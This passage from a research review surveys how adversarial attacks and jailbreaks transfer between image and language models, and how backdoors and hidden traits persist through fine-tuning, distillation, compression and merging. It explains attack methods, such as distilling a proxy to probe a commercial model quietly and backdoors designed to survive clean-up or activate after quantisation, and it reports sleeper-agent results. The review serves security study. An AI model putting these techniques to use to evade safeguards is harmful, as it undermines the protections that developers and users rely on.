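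The targeted attacks produced the chosen class on 3.9% of images for the ordinary classifier and 0.4% for CLIP. When the source model had light adversarial training, the rates rose to 33.4% for the classifier and 11.2% for CLIP. With somewhat stronger adversarial training, they were 36.0% and 26.7%. The ordinary classifier shared the source's task and was more vulnerable in all three cases, which supports the view that shared training makes transfer more likely even when designs differ. But CLIP had both different data and a different objective, so the gap can't be attributed to the images alone. These figures also understate how often the attacks cause errors, because an altered image that misses the chosen class may still produce another wrong answer.

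### Source models with adversarial training

Adversarial training is meant to protect a model, but it also makes attacks developed on that model more effective against other models, even those that have little in common with it.

Springer and colleagues compared attacks made using ResNet-50 networks trained to withstand alterations of different sizes. A small amount of adversarial training in the source network raised the success rate of targeted attacks on the eight convolutional networks from 15–78% to 52–84%. More training lowered the rate to 47–67% but continued to raise transfer to CLIP. Attacks from ordinary sources didn't transfer to targets that had undergone strong adversarial training, but success against those targets increased substantially with the robustness of the source.

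The proposed explanation is that ordinary networks rely on different sets of useful but fragile features. Light adversarial training removes the most fragile ones, and the remaining features overlap more with those other networks use. Heavy training removes so many that attacks no longer disturb the fragile features that ordinary targets depend on.

To test this, the team altered photographs so that the source model represented each one internally like a very different photograph, then measured whether the target model did the same. When the target was an ordinary vision transformer, the average cosine between its representations of the two photographs was 0.07 with an ordinary source, 0.20 with a lightly trained source and 0.09 with the most heavily trained source. This rise and fall matches the explanation, but all the sources were ResNet-50s, so the best amount of training could differ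 for other designs.

Awad and colleagues repeated the comparison using four designs as sources, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The sixteen targets were eight larger designs, also in both versions. The table gives the targets' average accuracy. The first row is an average of the accuracies the study lists for each target.

| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
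|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attacks built on ordinary sources | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Attacks built on adversarially trained sources | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The choice of source network changed the result by only 6 points on ordinary targets but by 35 points on adversarially trained ones. A developer who tests a defended model only with attacks from ordinary networks would therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

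In some cases, the ordinary source worked better, despite the average. Attacks made with an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of the larger DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks made with an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The same happened between two EfficientNets and between two vision transformers. Adversarially trained sources seem to work better mainly when the attacker lacks a model closely related to the target.

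To explain the pattern, Awad and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most influenced each network. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Different networks are likely to rely on the ostrich's shape, so an attack on those features should transfer better between them. A few such maps illustrate this explanation but are not enough to establish it.

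The 13.2% figure has two limitations. The adversarially trained targets had trained only against changes of up to 2 steps per pixel, while the attacks used up to 16, so the figure is little evidence of how they would fare against the smaller changes. They were also less accurate before any attack. Richards and colleagues nevertheless found something similar when source and target were both adversarially trained. In most combinations, the adversarially trained target was less accurate under attack than an undefended one, by up to 5.9 points on Mini-ImageNet, and the gap grew as source and target shared fewer classes.

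### Why rates from different studies don't line up

The permitted change to an image varies widely between studies. Mahmood and colleagues allowed about 8 brightness steps per pixel on CIFAR and 16 on ImageNet. Shao and colleagues went up to about 26, and Richards and colleagues allowed roughly 77, if their limit of 0.3 refers to the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise that strong could cause many errors alone. The 2016 experiments by Liu and colleagues limited the average change across the picture instead of the largest change to any pixel. That average was about 23, which is more than a limit of 16 allows for any single pixel. Shao and colleagues also noticed that attacks made using transformers could become stronger than those made using convolutional networks when the permitted change was large.

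A high success rate can also come from an unnecessarily large alteration. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, imagine an attacker who uses a robust network as the source and a fragile one as the target. Fooling the source takes a large change, and a change that large will fool the fragile network too. The high transfer rate is therefore little evidence of whether the attack direction found using the source was a good one.

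They therefore measured how far each image had to move in the transferred direction before the target got it wrong, and compared that distance with two others. A *white-box* attack, by someone with a copy of the target, needs the smallest change. A *black-box* attack, by someone who sees only the target's answers, needs a larger one and, in their tests, 2,000 queries per image. The score for a transferred attack is

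(black-box distance − transferred distance) ÷ (black-box distance − white-box distance),

using average distances. If the white-box attack needs a change of 1, the black-box attack 9 and the transferred attack 5, the score is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. A score below zero means that the attacker would have needed a smaller change by ignoring other models and querying the target.

Maho and colleagues applied this score to 48 ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs that all of them classified correctly. When source and target came from different families, the average score was below zero. For one target, the white-box attack reached a 50% success rate with an average change of 0.19 steps per pixel, while the black-box attack needed 9.7 steps per pixel to reach the same rate. A source picked at random did worse than the black-box attack almost half the time. Even the best single source for a target scored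 below 0.5, and it was the best choice for only about 60% of the images.

Sources from the same family as the target generally did better, with scores near 0.7 within the MobileNetV2 and ReXNet families. There were exceptions, such as EfficientNet-B0, which was a better source against a large MixNet than a medium-sized MixNet was. These results are evidence against the common claim that adversarial examples transfer easily between networks. Transferred attacks can still do harm, because they need few or no queries and so can work against a system that an attacker can't probe thousands of times. The warning about sturdy sources also applies less to the findings on adversarial training, since Springer's and Awad's groups both used the same per-pixel limit for every source.

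The attack method matters about as much as the choice of models. In tests by Maho and colleagues, the best score was 0.52 for a method designed to transfer and 0.27 for an ordinary white-box method, although the ordinary methods did better on images that needed only a small change. A more thorough attack on the source model doesn't always transfer better. When Liu and colleagues optimised attacks until they fooled GoogLeNet on every image, three ResNets still classified 34% to 39% of the images correctly. A quicker method, which follows the gradient once, failed to fool GoogLeNet on 1% of the images, but the ResNets classified only 17% to 25% correctly. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) criticises the early studies for overlooking the properties of the attacks.

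Errors that the target made before the attack can also inflate the success rate. The ordinary targets in the tests by Awad and colleagues already got about 22% of the photographs wrong. The attack lowered their accuracy to 32.9%, a drop of 58% relative to their original accuracy. Counting every error as a success would give a rate of 67%. Mahmood and colleagues avoided the problem by using only images that both models classified correctly.

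The first two rows of the table below come from the same CIFAR tests and can be compared directly. The other rows use different measures. Mamede and colleagues' tests on 60 deepfake detectors also support the view that sharing either data or architecture increases transfer on average.

| What the models share | Range of results | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data and architecture | 71–100% of untargeted attacks transferred to a separately trained copy | Moderate: a direct test of eight designs, though some copies may share pre-trained weights |
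| Data only | 23–93% within a family of designs; 3–64% between families | Strong that rates vary widely and depend on direction; weak as a forecast for one pair |
| Architecture only | Correlation between success and shared images from −0.43 to 0.82 | Limited: the images always came from one collection |
| Neither | 0.4–27% of targeted attacks from a ResNet-50 produced the chosen class on CLIP | Weak: one target and one source design, with a different training objective as well |

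## Experiments on language models

An attack's success is harder to measure on a language model than on an image classifier, whose labels are either right or wrong. A language model that receives a jailbreak may refuse, give detailed harmful instructions or produce something in between, so someone has to decide which answers count as a success. The same model may also refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Because large language models are expensive to train, researchers mostly compare finished ones instead of training dozens that differ in a single respect.

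### Early results that disagreed

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues reported that jailbreaks built on small open models also worked on commercial ones. Their attack adds a *suffix*, a string of apparent nonsense, to a harmful request. They used a program to find suffixes that worked on two families of open chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco, for 25 harmful requests. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models with 388 other requests. GPT-3.5 complied with more than 80% of these, GPT-4 with about half, Google's PaLM 2 with 66% and Anthropic's Claude 2 with 2.1%. Without a suffix, none complied with more than 8%.

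The high figures count a request as a success if any one of several suffixes worked. A single suffix succeeded on fewer than half of the requests to GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggested that the rates on the GPT models may be high because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. But PaLM 2, which had no known link of that kind, still complied with two requests in three.

Meade, Patel and Reddy disputed the general claim in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), finding that suffixes of the same kind transferred poorly and inconsistently across 13 open models. The results depended heavily on how a model had learned to refuse. Models that had learned by imitating examples of good answers, as Vicuna had, were easy to jailbreak even though they refused plain harmful requests. Models that had gone through *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on comparisons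 between better and worse answers, were very hard to jailbreak even with a suffix built directly on them. When an attack fails to transfer to such a model, the reason may be that the model is hard to attack rather than that it differs from the source.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer and colleagues optimised images, rather than text, to jailbreak more than 40 open vision-language models, 18 of which they had made for the study. The images worked on the models they were optimised against but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same language model or image component. They did transfer to some extent between models with the same pre-training and starting weights but slightly different later training data, and between copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Attacking a larger group of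 "highly-similar" models also greatly improved transfer to a particular target, according to the abstract. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that these attacks act on models' internal representations.

These results don't contradict each other, because the attacks, targets and ways of counting differed. But a firm couldn't have used the results to predict whether a new jailbreak would work on its own model.

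### One set of jailbreaks on 20 models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for measurable properties that could predict whether a jailbreak transfers from one model to another. They revised the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations and retitled it *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

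The experiment used 20 open models from three families: seven from Meta's Llama, seven from Google's Gemma and six from Alibaba's Qwen. They ranged from 500 million to 70 billion weights. Each model could serve as the source for the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs. The jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 ways of disguising or reframing a request to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. Every model answered every prompt ten times.

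Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each answer from 0 for safe or irrelevant to 1 for fully helpful and harmful. A jailbreak's *strength* on a model is the average of the ten scores, and its *success* is the highest. The team counted a model as jailbroken if the jailbreak's success was at least 0.5. If a model refuses nine times and gives a fully harmful answer once, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.1 but a success of 1.

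The team took the prompts from a fixed set rather than building them on the source model. The test therefore shows whether a prompt that is strong on one model is likely to succeed on another. A firm faces the same question when it reads about a jailbreak already in circulation.

To measure representation similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal numbers at the last piece of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each prompt, they listed its 100 *nearest neighbours*, the other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbours in both models' lists divided by the number in at least one, with both numbers totalled over all prompts.

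Suppose each list had three neighbours instead of 100. If one model's nearest neighbours for a prompt are a, b and c, and the other's are b, c and d, then two neighbours (b and c) are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. With lists of 100, a score of 0.5 means that the models share about 67 neighbours per prompt. Two random lists would share about one and score 0.005. The team rarely saw a score above 0.5.

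This measure works for models with different tokenisers or different numbers of internal values, because it uses only the neighbour lists. Like centred kernel alignment, it ignores rotations, but that matters less here because the jailbreaks were ordinary text.

The team summarised the results for each pair with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that strength on the source perfectly separates the successes from the failures.

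A high AUROC doesn't mean that many attacks succeed. In this invented example, four of six prompts have a strength of at least 0.5 on the source:

| Prompt | Strength on the source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Succeeds | Fails |
| 2 | 0.8 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 3 | 0.7 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 4 | 0.6 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 5 | 0.2 | Fails | Succeeds |
| 6 | 0.1 | Fails | Succeeds |

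Target B is more exposed than target A, because three of the four strong prompts transfer to B (75%) and only one transfers to A (25%). Yet the AUROC is 1 for A, because the one prompt that succeeds is the strongest on the source, and 0 for B, because the one prompt that fails is the strongest.

Across the real models, pairs with high similarity never had a low AUROC, but some pairs with low similarity also had a high one. If a jailbreak is strong on a very similar model, a firm has good reason to test its own. It can't conclude that its model is safe just because the jailbroken model is dissimilar. Angell (2026) called the correlation loose in a February talk.

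High scores between dissimilar models may be partly due to the prompts. Some disguises scramble a request too thoroughly for a model to interpret. If such prompts fail on every model while a few well-written ones succeed on most, ranking prompts by their strength on one model will predict fairly well which ones succeed on another, even if the two models are very different internally.

The correlation was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens as models grow. But only six of the 20 models were that large, and three of those were Llama models of the same size. Similarity is the same in both directions, and the team averaged the AUROC over both, so the 380 ordered pairs give 190 distinct data points, and the six large models give only 15. The team also chose to measure similarity at the layer that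 best predicted transfer, so the correlation might be somewhat weaker on a fresh set of models.

An audience member at Angell's talk described a case that the measure could miss. A model before and after its safety training would represent harmless prompts in nearly the same way, but only the trained version would refuse harmful requests. Angell agreed that someone could construct a counterexample. All 20 models in the study had safety training, so the finding that very similar models never showed weak transfer may not apply to a descendant whose developer has added or removed safeguards.

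### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, which a correlation among finished models can't show, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make one model, the student, more like another, the teacher. The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and the student trained on its answers. The student also trained on 5,120 of its own refusals, because fine-tuning on harmless material alone tends to damage a model's safeguards. The teacher received no harmful requests during distillation.

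They did this for three pairs, each with a teacher and student from different families. Distilling Gemma 2 27B into Qwen 2.5 14B raised their similarity the most, from 0.28 to 0.42. The two models agreed on about 44 in 100 neighbours before distillation and about 59 afterwards. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

The team then selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and measured how well they worked on the teacher. In all three pairs, and at every threshold for "strong" the team tried, these jailbreaks worked better on the teacher after distillation than before. The gains were small for the smaller models and larger for the bigger ones.

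Distillation made the student a better guide to the teacher's weaknesses without changing the teacher or the prompts in the fixed set. The improvement came from a change in which prompts were strong on the student. In one example from Angell's talk, a well-known prompt that asks the model to play an amoral character scored nearly 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but did poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen had trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse that prompt too. The prompt therefore dropped off the list of strong ones, which raised the list's average success on Llama.

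In a second test, the team optimised new attack suffixes against each student before and after distillation. The suffixes from the distilled student always transferred better. Someone could therefore study a commercial model's weaknesses without sending it anything that looks like an attack until the end.

These experiments are the best evidence that similarity contributes to transfer, because Angell and colleagues changed similarity deliberately. In 2025 they called the effect causal, but in the abstract of the 2026 version they wrote more cautiously that distillation "systematically increases transfer". The caution seems right, since distillation changes much about a model besides its similarity score. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same pattern. They suggest that this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas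 a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model. They also tested only three pairs of models, one set of training choices and one kind of new attack.

Some of the effect may also come from extra training of any kind. When someone raised this at the talk about Qwen's new refusals, Angell replied that the team didn't have enough evidence to distinguish the effects of fine-tuning itself from what the student learned from the teacher. Training a second copy of the student on harmless answers from an unrelated model would help settle the question.

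Distillation within a family, such as Llama 3 8B into a 3-billion-weight Llama, had almost no effect on similarity. The team reasons that small models are often already distilled from larger relatives or trained on the same data, so further distillation adds little. This result concerns only similarity and doesn't show that jailbreaks fail to transfer within a family.

### Which attacks transfer

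Whether a jailbreak transfers depends on the kind of jailbreak as well as the pair of models. In their 2026 abstract, Angell and colleagues report that persona-style jailbreaks, which use a role or a plausible reason for asking, transfer far more often than prompts that encode the request in a cipher. They think that natural-language jailbreaks exploit something the models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. Some ciphers may fail simply because the model doesn't properly understand the request, as in a case Angell described where a model gave a harmless answer to a request with the vowels removed.

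Even persona prompts can work much better on some models than on others. Angell estimated that the amoral-character prompt worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models, so success on one popular model would have been a poor guide to the other 19.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines nonsense suffixes in more detail. The team used two models from 2023, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B, and two from 2024, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. On each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions and tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. Most of the study concerns whether a suffix generated for one question works on others. The team tested transfer between models only with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2.

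Ball and colleagues' explanation uses the *refusal direction*, which they found by averaging a model's activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that moving a model's activations along this direction makes it refuse even harmless requests. For each question, Ball and colleagues measured how far the activations lay along the direction before any attack, how far the suffix shifted them in the opposite direction, and how far it shifted them perpendicular to it.

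The push was the best predictor of success on three of the four models. On the fourth, Vicuna, the question's starting position was a better predictor. With the other two features at their averages, one standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. After adjustment for the other features, more sideways movement was associated with higher success on two models and lower success on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the question that produced a suffix and the question it was tried on predicted little, explaining at most 4.8% of the variation.

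Suffixes also transferred much better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than in the opposite direction. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the better aligned of the two, so an attack that breaks it might be more than strong enough to break Qwen. A similarity score can't account for this difference because, like the cosine between two gradients, it is the same in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged over both directions, which would also have hidden the difference.

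The features predicted successful transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen much as they predicted success within Qwen, and an increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. No feature was statistically significant for transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because there were so few successes to analyse. Results from one pair of models are weak evidence for a claim about transfer in general.

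To test whether the push helps cause success or is only a by-product of it, the team changed the search to favour suffixes with a stronger push. On Llama 3.2, the best setting raised the number of successes from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 combinations (1.4% to 2.1%). At stronger settings, the number fell again. This supports a causal role for the push, but the success rate was very low with or without the change.

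The features are more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting exposure. Computing them requires a model's internal numbers, which customers of a commercial model don't have. Anyone who has them can run the attack directly. The results also may not apply to persona prompts, which Angell suspects work through a different mechanism. He also thinks most current models refuse prompts with nonsense suffixes.

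### What a model family has in common

Members of a *model family* usually share training data, architecture, a tokeniser and safety training, and some may be distilled from others. If a jailbreak works on both Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, any of these could be the reason. The comparison can't separate these causes because they vary together, a problem statisticians call a *confound*.

The confound affects the study of 20 models. Angell plotted the pairs by family and found that models from different families were less similar. He said this was expected, because models in one family may share training data or descend from one another. Part of the link between similarity and transfer may therefore come from family membership. Of the 190 distinct pairs, 57 were within a family, and some of these were successive releases of a model of the same size, such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

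The cause of the weakness determines which models outside the family could share it. If it comes from the tokeniser, models from other developers that use the same tokeniser could have it. If it comes from a set of example refusals, the models at risk are those trained on the same examples, whatever their design. If it comes from patterns in ordinary web text, nearly every language model could have it. A report that says only "other Llama models are affected" doesn't help a firm that runs a different model work out which of these cases applies.

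Meta, Google and Alibaba publish the weights of these models but not the full training data, so researchers can compare architectures and tokenisers exactly but have to guess how much the training data overlap. Two models from different families may have been trained on many of the same web pages.

Mamede and colleagues varied one factor at a time in their tests on deepfake detectors, but no experiment in the study of 20 language models did this. The distillation experiments come closest, because each student model kept its own architecture, tokeniser and pre-training and changed only through fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. They suggest that models can come to share weaknesses without a common design. But the answers reflected the teacher's writing style, knowledge and habits of caution together, and the experiments don't show which of these mattered.

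The early work on images has a similar limit. Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer between models that shared pre-training and starting weights, but such models also have the same architecture and image processing. The many pairs in which transfer failed are more informative, since some had the same language model or the same image component. Sharing one of those parts was evidently not enough for transfer.

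### How judging and repetition change the transfer rate

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether small models could help screen prompts for large ones. It defines transfer by a criterion chosen in advance, such as a safety classifier or human labels. The same answers can give a different transfer rate under a different criterion.

The simplest automatic judges search an answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count any answer without them as a successful jailbreak, even if it is vague, irrelevant or wrong. According to Angell and colleagues, weak judges often make this error and so greatly overestimate transfer.

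In an invented example, a source model answers 300 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts and refuses the rest, but only 200 of its answers are harmful. The target model answers 150 of the same 300 prompts, and gives harmful answers to 40 of the 200 that drew harmful answers from the source. A judge that checks only for refusals gives a transfer rate of 50% (150 of 300), while one that checks for harmful content gives 20% (40 of 200). The choice of judge changes both the numerator and the denominator, so a reader can't correct the published rate without seeing the answers.

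The 2026 work on draft models gives an example of a jailbreak that drew unsafe responses from both a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and OPT-125m, which has 125 million. OPT-125m is a 2022 model without safety training, so it had no trained refusals for the jailbreak to overcome. Without a control test of the same request with no jailbreak, the example is not evidence of transfer. To avoid this problem, Ball and colleagues excluded questions that a model already answered without a suffix from their charts of transfer.

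Ball and colleagues also checked their automatic judge against people, who agreed with it 98.65% of the time. The significance of this figure depends on the mix of successes and failures among the answers checked. One of their tests on Llama 3.2 had a success rate of 1.4%, so a judge that called every answer in that test a failure would be right about 98.6% of the time. Reporting the judge's error rate separately for harmful and harmless answers would avoid this problem.

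Testing a prompt too few times can hide a vulnerability. Angell and colleagues compared ten answers that a model gave to the same prompt. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter the gap was at least 0.75. A test with one answer per prompt would record many of these jailbreaks as failures. Earlier researchers found that GPT-4's answers varied even when it was set to choose the most likely next piece of text each time, so that setting doesn't always solve the problem.

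A jailbreak's measured success rate rises predictably with the number of attempts. If a target gives a harmful answer to a certain jailbreak one time in ten, a test with a single attempt has a 10% chance of recording a success. A test that makes ten attempts and keeps the most harmful answer has a 65% chance. Both results are correct, but the first is closer to what one user would see on one try, and the second to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

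Angell has since said that ten answers are far too few to detect rare failures. In later work, his group drew 10,000 answers to each of the 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak, and found that a model answered some of them harmfully only about once in 1,000 or 5,000 attempts. Ten attempts would reveal a one-in-1,000 failure only about 1% of the time. A service that receives millions of requests could produce such answers regularly, so a report that a jailbreak "did not transfer" should give the number of attempts.

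## Flaws passed on through shared weights, shared data and shared parts

In the experiments so far, models mostly picked up the same weakness separately. A flaw can also spread from one model to another, or from a common source to several, when developers reuse weights, training data or components. Researchers usually study this by planting a flaw in the source and checking for it in the models that reuse that source. The spread of a planted flaw is easier to measure than that of a natural one because researchers know exactly what to look for, but a planted flaw may last longer or fade faster.

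### Backdoors after fine-tuning

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that recognised American road signs. When they retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still caused errors. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted backdoors in pre-trained language models, and the backdoors still worked after fine-tuning for a particular task.

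In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how long such backdoors last in three small language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The models had to label sentences as positive or negative, and the trigger made them decline to answer. The team then fine-tuned each model twice on clean data. The first round used the same sentiment task, as a user might do to clean up a suspect model. The second used mathematics and programming problems mixed with sentiment examples. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which the trigger worked at the start and after each round.

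| Kind of backdoor | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare text pieces | 100 → 70 → under 30 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Trigger optimised to work well at release | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Direct edit to the weights | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| Trigger designed to survive training | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

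Clean fine-tuning greatly weakened the first two kinds, though not always in the first round, and barely affected the last. In one case the trigger's success rate fell to 4% and then rose to 17% during training on unrelated tasks, so a low rate after one round of cleaning may not last. Cui and colleagues also report "persistence", the final success rate divided by the initial one. The weight edits have a persistence of about 100% on two of the models, although the trigger only ever worked about half the time.

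Developers who try to preserve a model's existing skills may preserve the backdoor too. When the second round of training on the larger Qwen model contained no sentiment examples, the most durable backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on the sentiment task also fell, to 81%. Mixing in clean sentiment examples kept accuracy at 88% and the backdoor's success rate at 100%. The models were very small and the planted behaviour was simple, so the percentages themselves may not apply to a commercial system.

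The best-known result on safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) summarises it as showing that a backdoor that made a model write insecure code stayed active through safety training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but calls the evidence inconclusive for backdoors that enter during pre-training, because Hubinger's group planted theirs after that stage.

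### Jailbreaks found on an open base model

Many companies fine-tune a published model and keep the result private. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined whether an attacker who has the published model can jailbreak its private descendants without sending them test queries. They optimised nonsense suffixes on several published models and tried them on five fine-tuned descendants of each. In every case, suffixes from a descendant's own parent worked significantly better than suffixes from unrelated models.

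Their transfer rate is the number of prompts that succeed on both models divided by the number tried, so a parent that is easy to attack would get a higher rate even if its attacks carried over no better. But this can't explain the main result, which is that each parent's suffixes worked best on its own descendants. If it did, suffixes from an easily attacked parent would have worked best on every parent's descendants.

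Tan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the parent model's internal representations to predict which jailbreaks that worked on the parent would also work on its descendants. The classifier could separate the jailbreaks that transferred from those that didn't, so at least part of what makes a jailbreak transferable is present before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses that the parent didn't have. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user doesn't intend this. A descendant may therefore answer a harmful request that its parent refuses, so a report that finds no flaw in the parent doesn't establish that the descendant is safe.

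### Compressed and merged copies

Operators often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. *Quantisation* stores each weight with less precision, and *pruning* removes weights that seem to matter little. The compressed copy behaves much like the original on ordinary inputs, but it may not have the same flaws. An attacker can design a backdoor that stays dormant in the original and becomes active only after compression.

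*All-in-One* (2026) reproduced two earlier attacks of this kind. The first, designed for quantisation, succeeded 96% of the time after 4-bit quantisation and 1% after pruning. The second, designed for pruning, succeeded 67% of the time after pruning and 8% after quantisation. Two firms that download the same file could therefore face different risks if they compress it differently. Choosing an unusual compression method isn't a reliable defence, because *All-in-One* also presents an attack that works under several methods. On two further models, this attack succeeded at least 20% of the time in most settings tested.

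Testing the original file therefore can't show whether the compressed copy is safe, as *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out. The problem may not require a malicious developer. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) starts from an unmodified open model and searches for a single suffix that jailbreaks its 4-bit copy while the full model still refuses. If such suffixes are common, a firm has to test the version it runs.

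Merging models can weaken a backdoor or pass it on. The simplest kind of merge averages two models' weights. If only one model has a backdoor, an equal average halves the weight changes that created it. *BadJudge* (2025) cites earlier work in which this was enough to dilute the backdoor's effect, and uses merging as a defence. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) warns that a merged language model may still inherit a backdoor from one malicious parent model.

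The order of merging and cleaning can matter too. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies a backdoor designed to appear only after a merge. Fine-tuning the merged model reduced the attack's success rate to below 25%. Fine-tuning the malicious parent before the merge exposed the backdoor early, and it then passed into the merged model. Clean-up also worked poorly on models merged with a technique called TIES, where the attack's success rate stayed above 80%.

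### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the rest, so the student never receives the instruction about cats. They then ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and it sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

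Cloud's group reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models when the teacher and student had the same base model. A preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. When the group shuffled the numbers across the teacher's answers, much less of the preference passed to the student, which suggested that the signal was in the order of the numbers rather than their frequency.

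The group also gave a mathematical reason why the same starting weights should help, which is easiest to follow for one small training step. Suppose the base model has weights *w* and the teacher has weights *w* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about *Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output number changes with each weight. A student that starts at *w* and takes a step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's changes its weights by a small positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The dot product of this step with *d* is the same multiple of |*Jd*|², which can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction, or at least not against it, whatever the prompt is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with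 other starting weights, because its *J* is different.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment had mixed results. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found strong transfer of a preference for cats in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found transfer in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

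Some of the disagreement is about the method of fine-tuning. Most of these experiments used *LoRA*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they retrained all the weights, so they concluded that it is an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found it typically absent when they retrained all the weights, but they restored it by adding explicit penalties that constrain the training. More data also strengthened it. A third group, discussed below, observed it in a very small model after retraining all the weights, so the effect isn't unique to LoRA, but it does depend heavily on how the student is trained.

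Whether a student model shows an inherited trait also depends on the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions that come before a user's message. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. When Qwen's default system prompt was used in both training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With no system prompt in the test, the figure was 13%. A firm that tests a model under one system prompt and runs it under another could miss an inherited trait.

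Whether teacher and student need the same base model is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they need the same starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in both directions between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. The student named the animal at most 1.3 percentage points more often than before training, and less often in four of the six tests.

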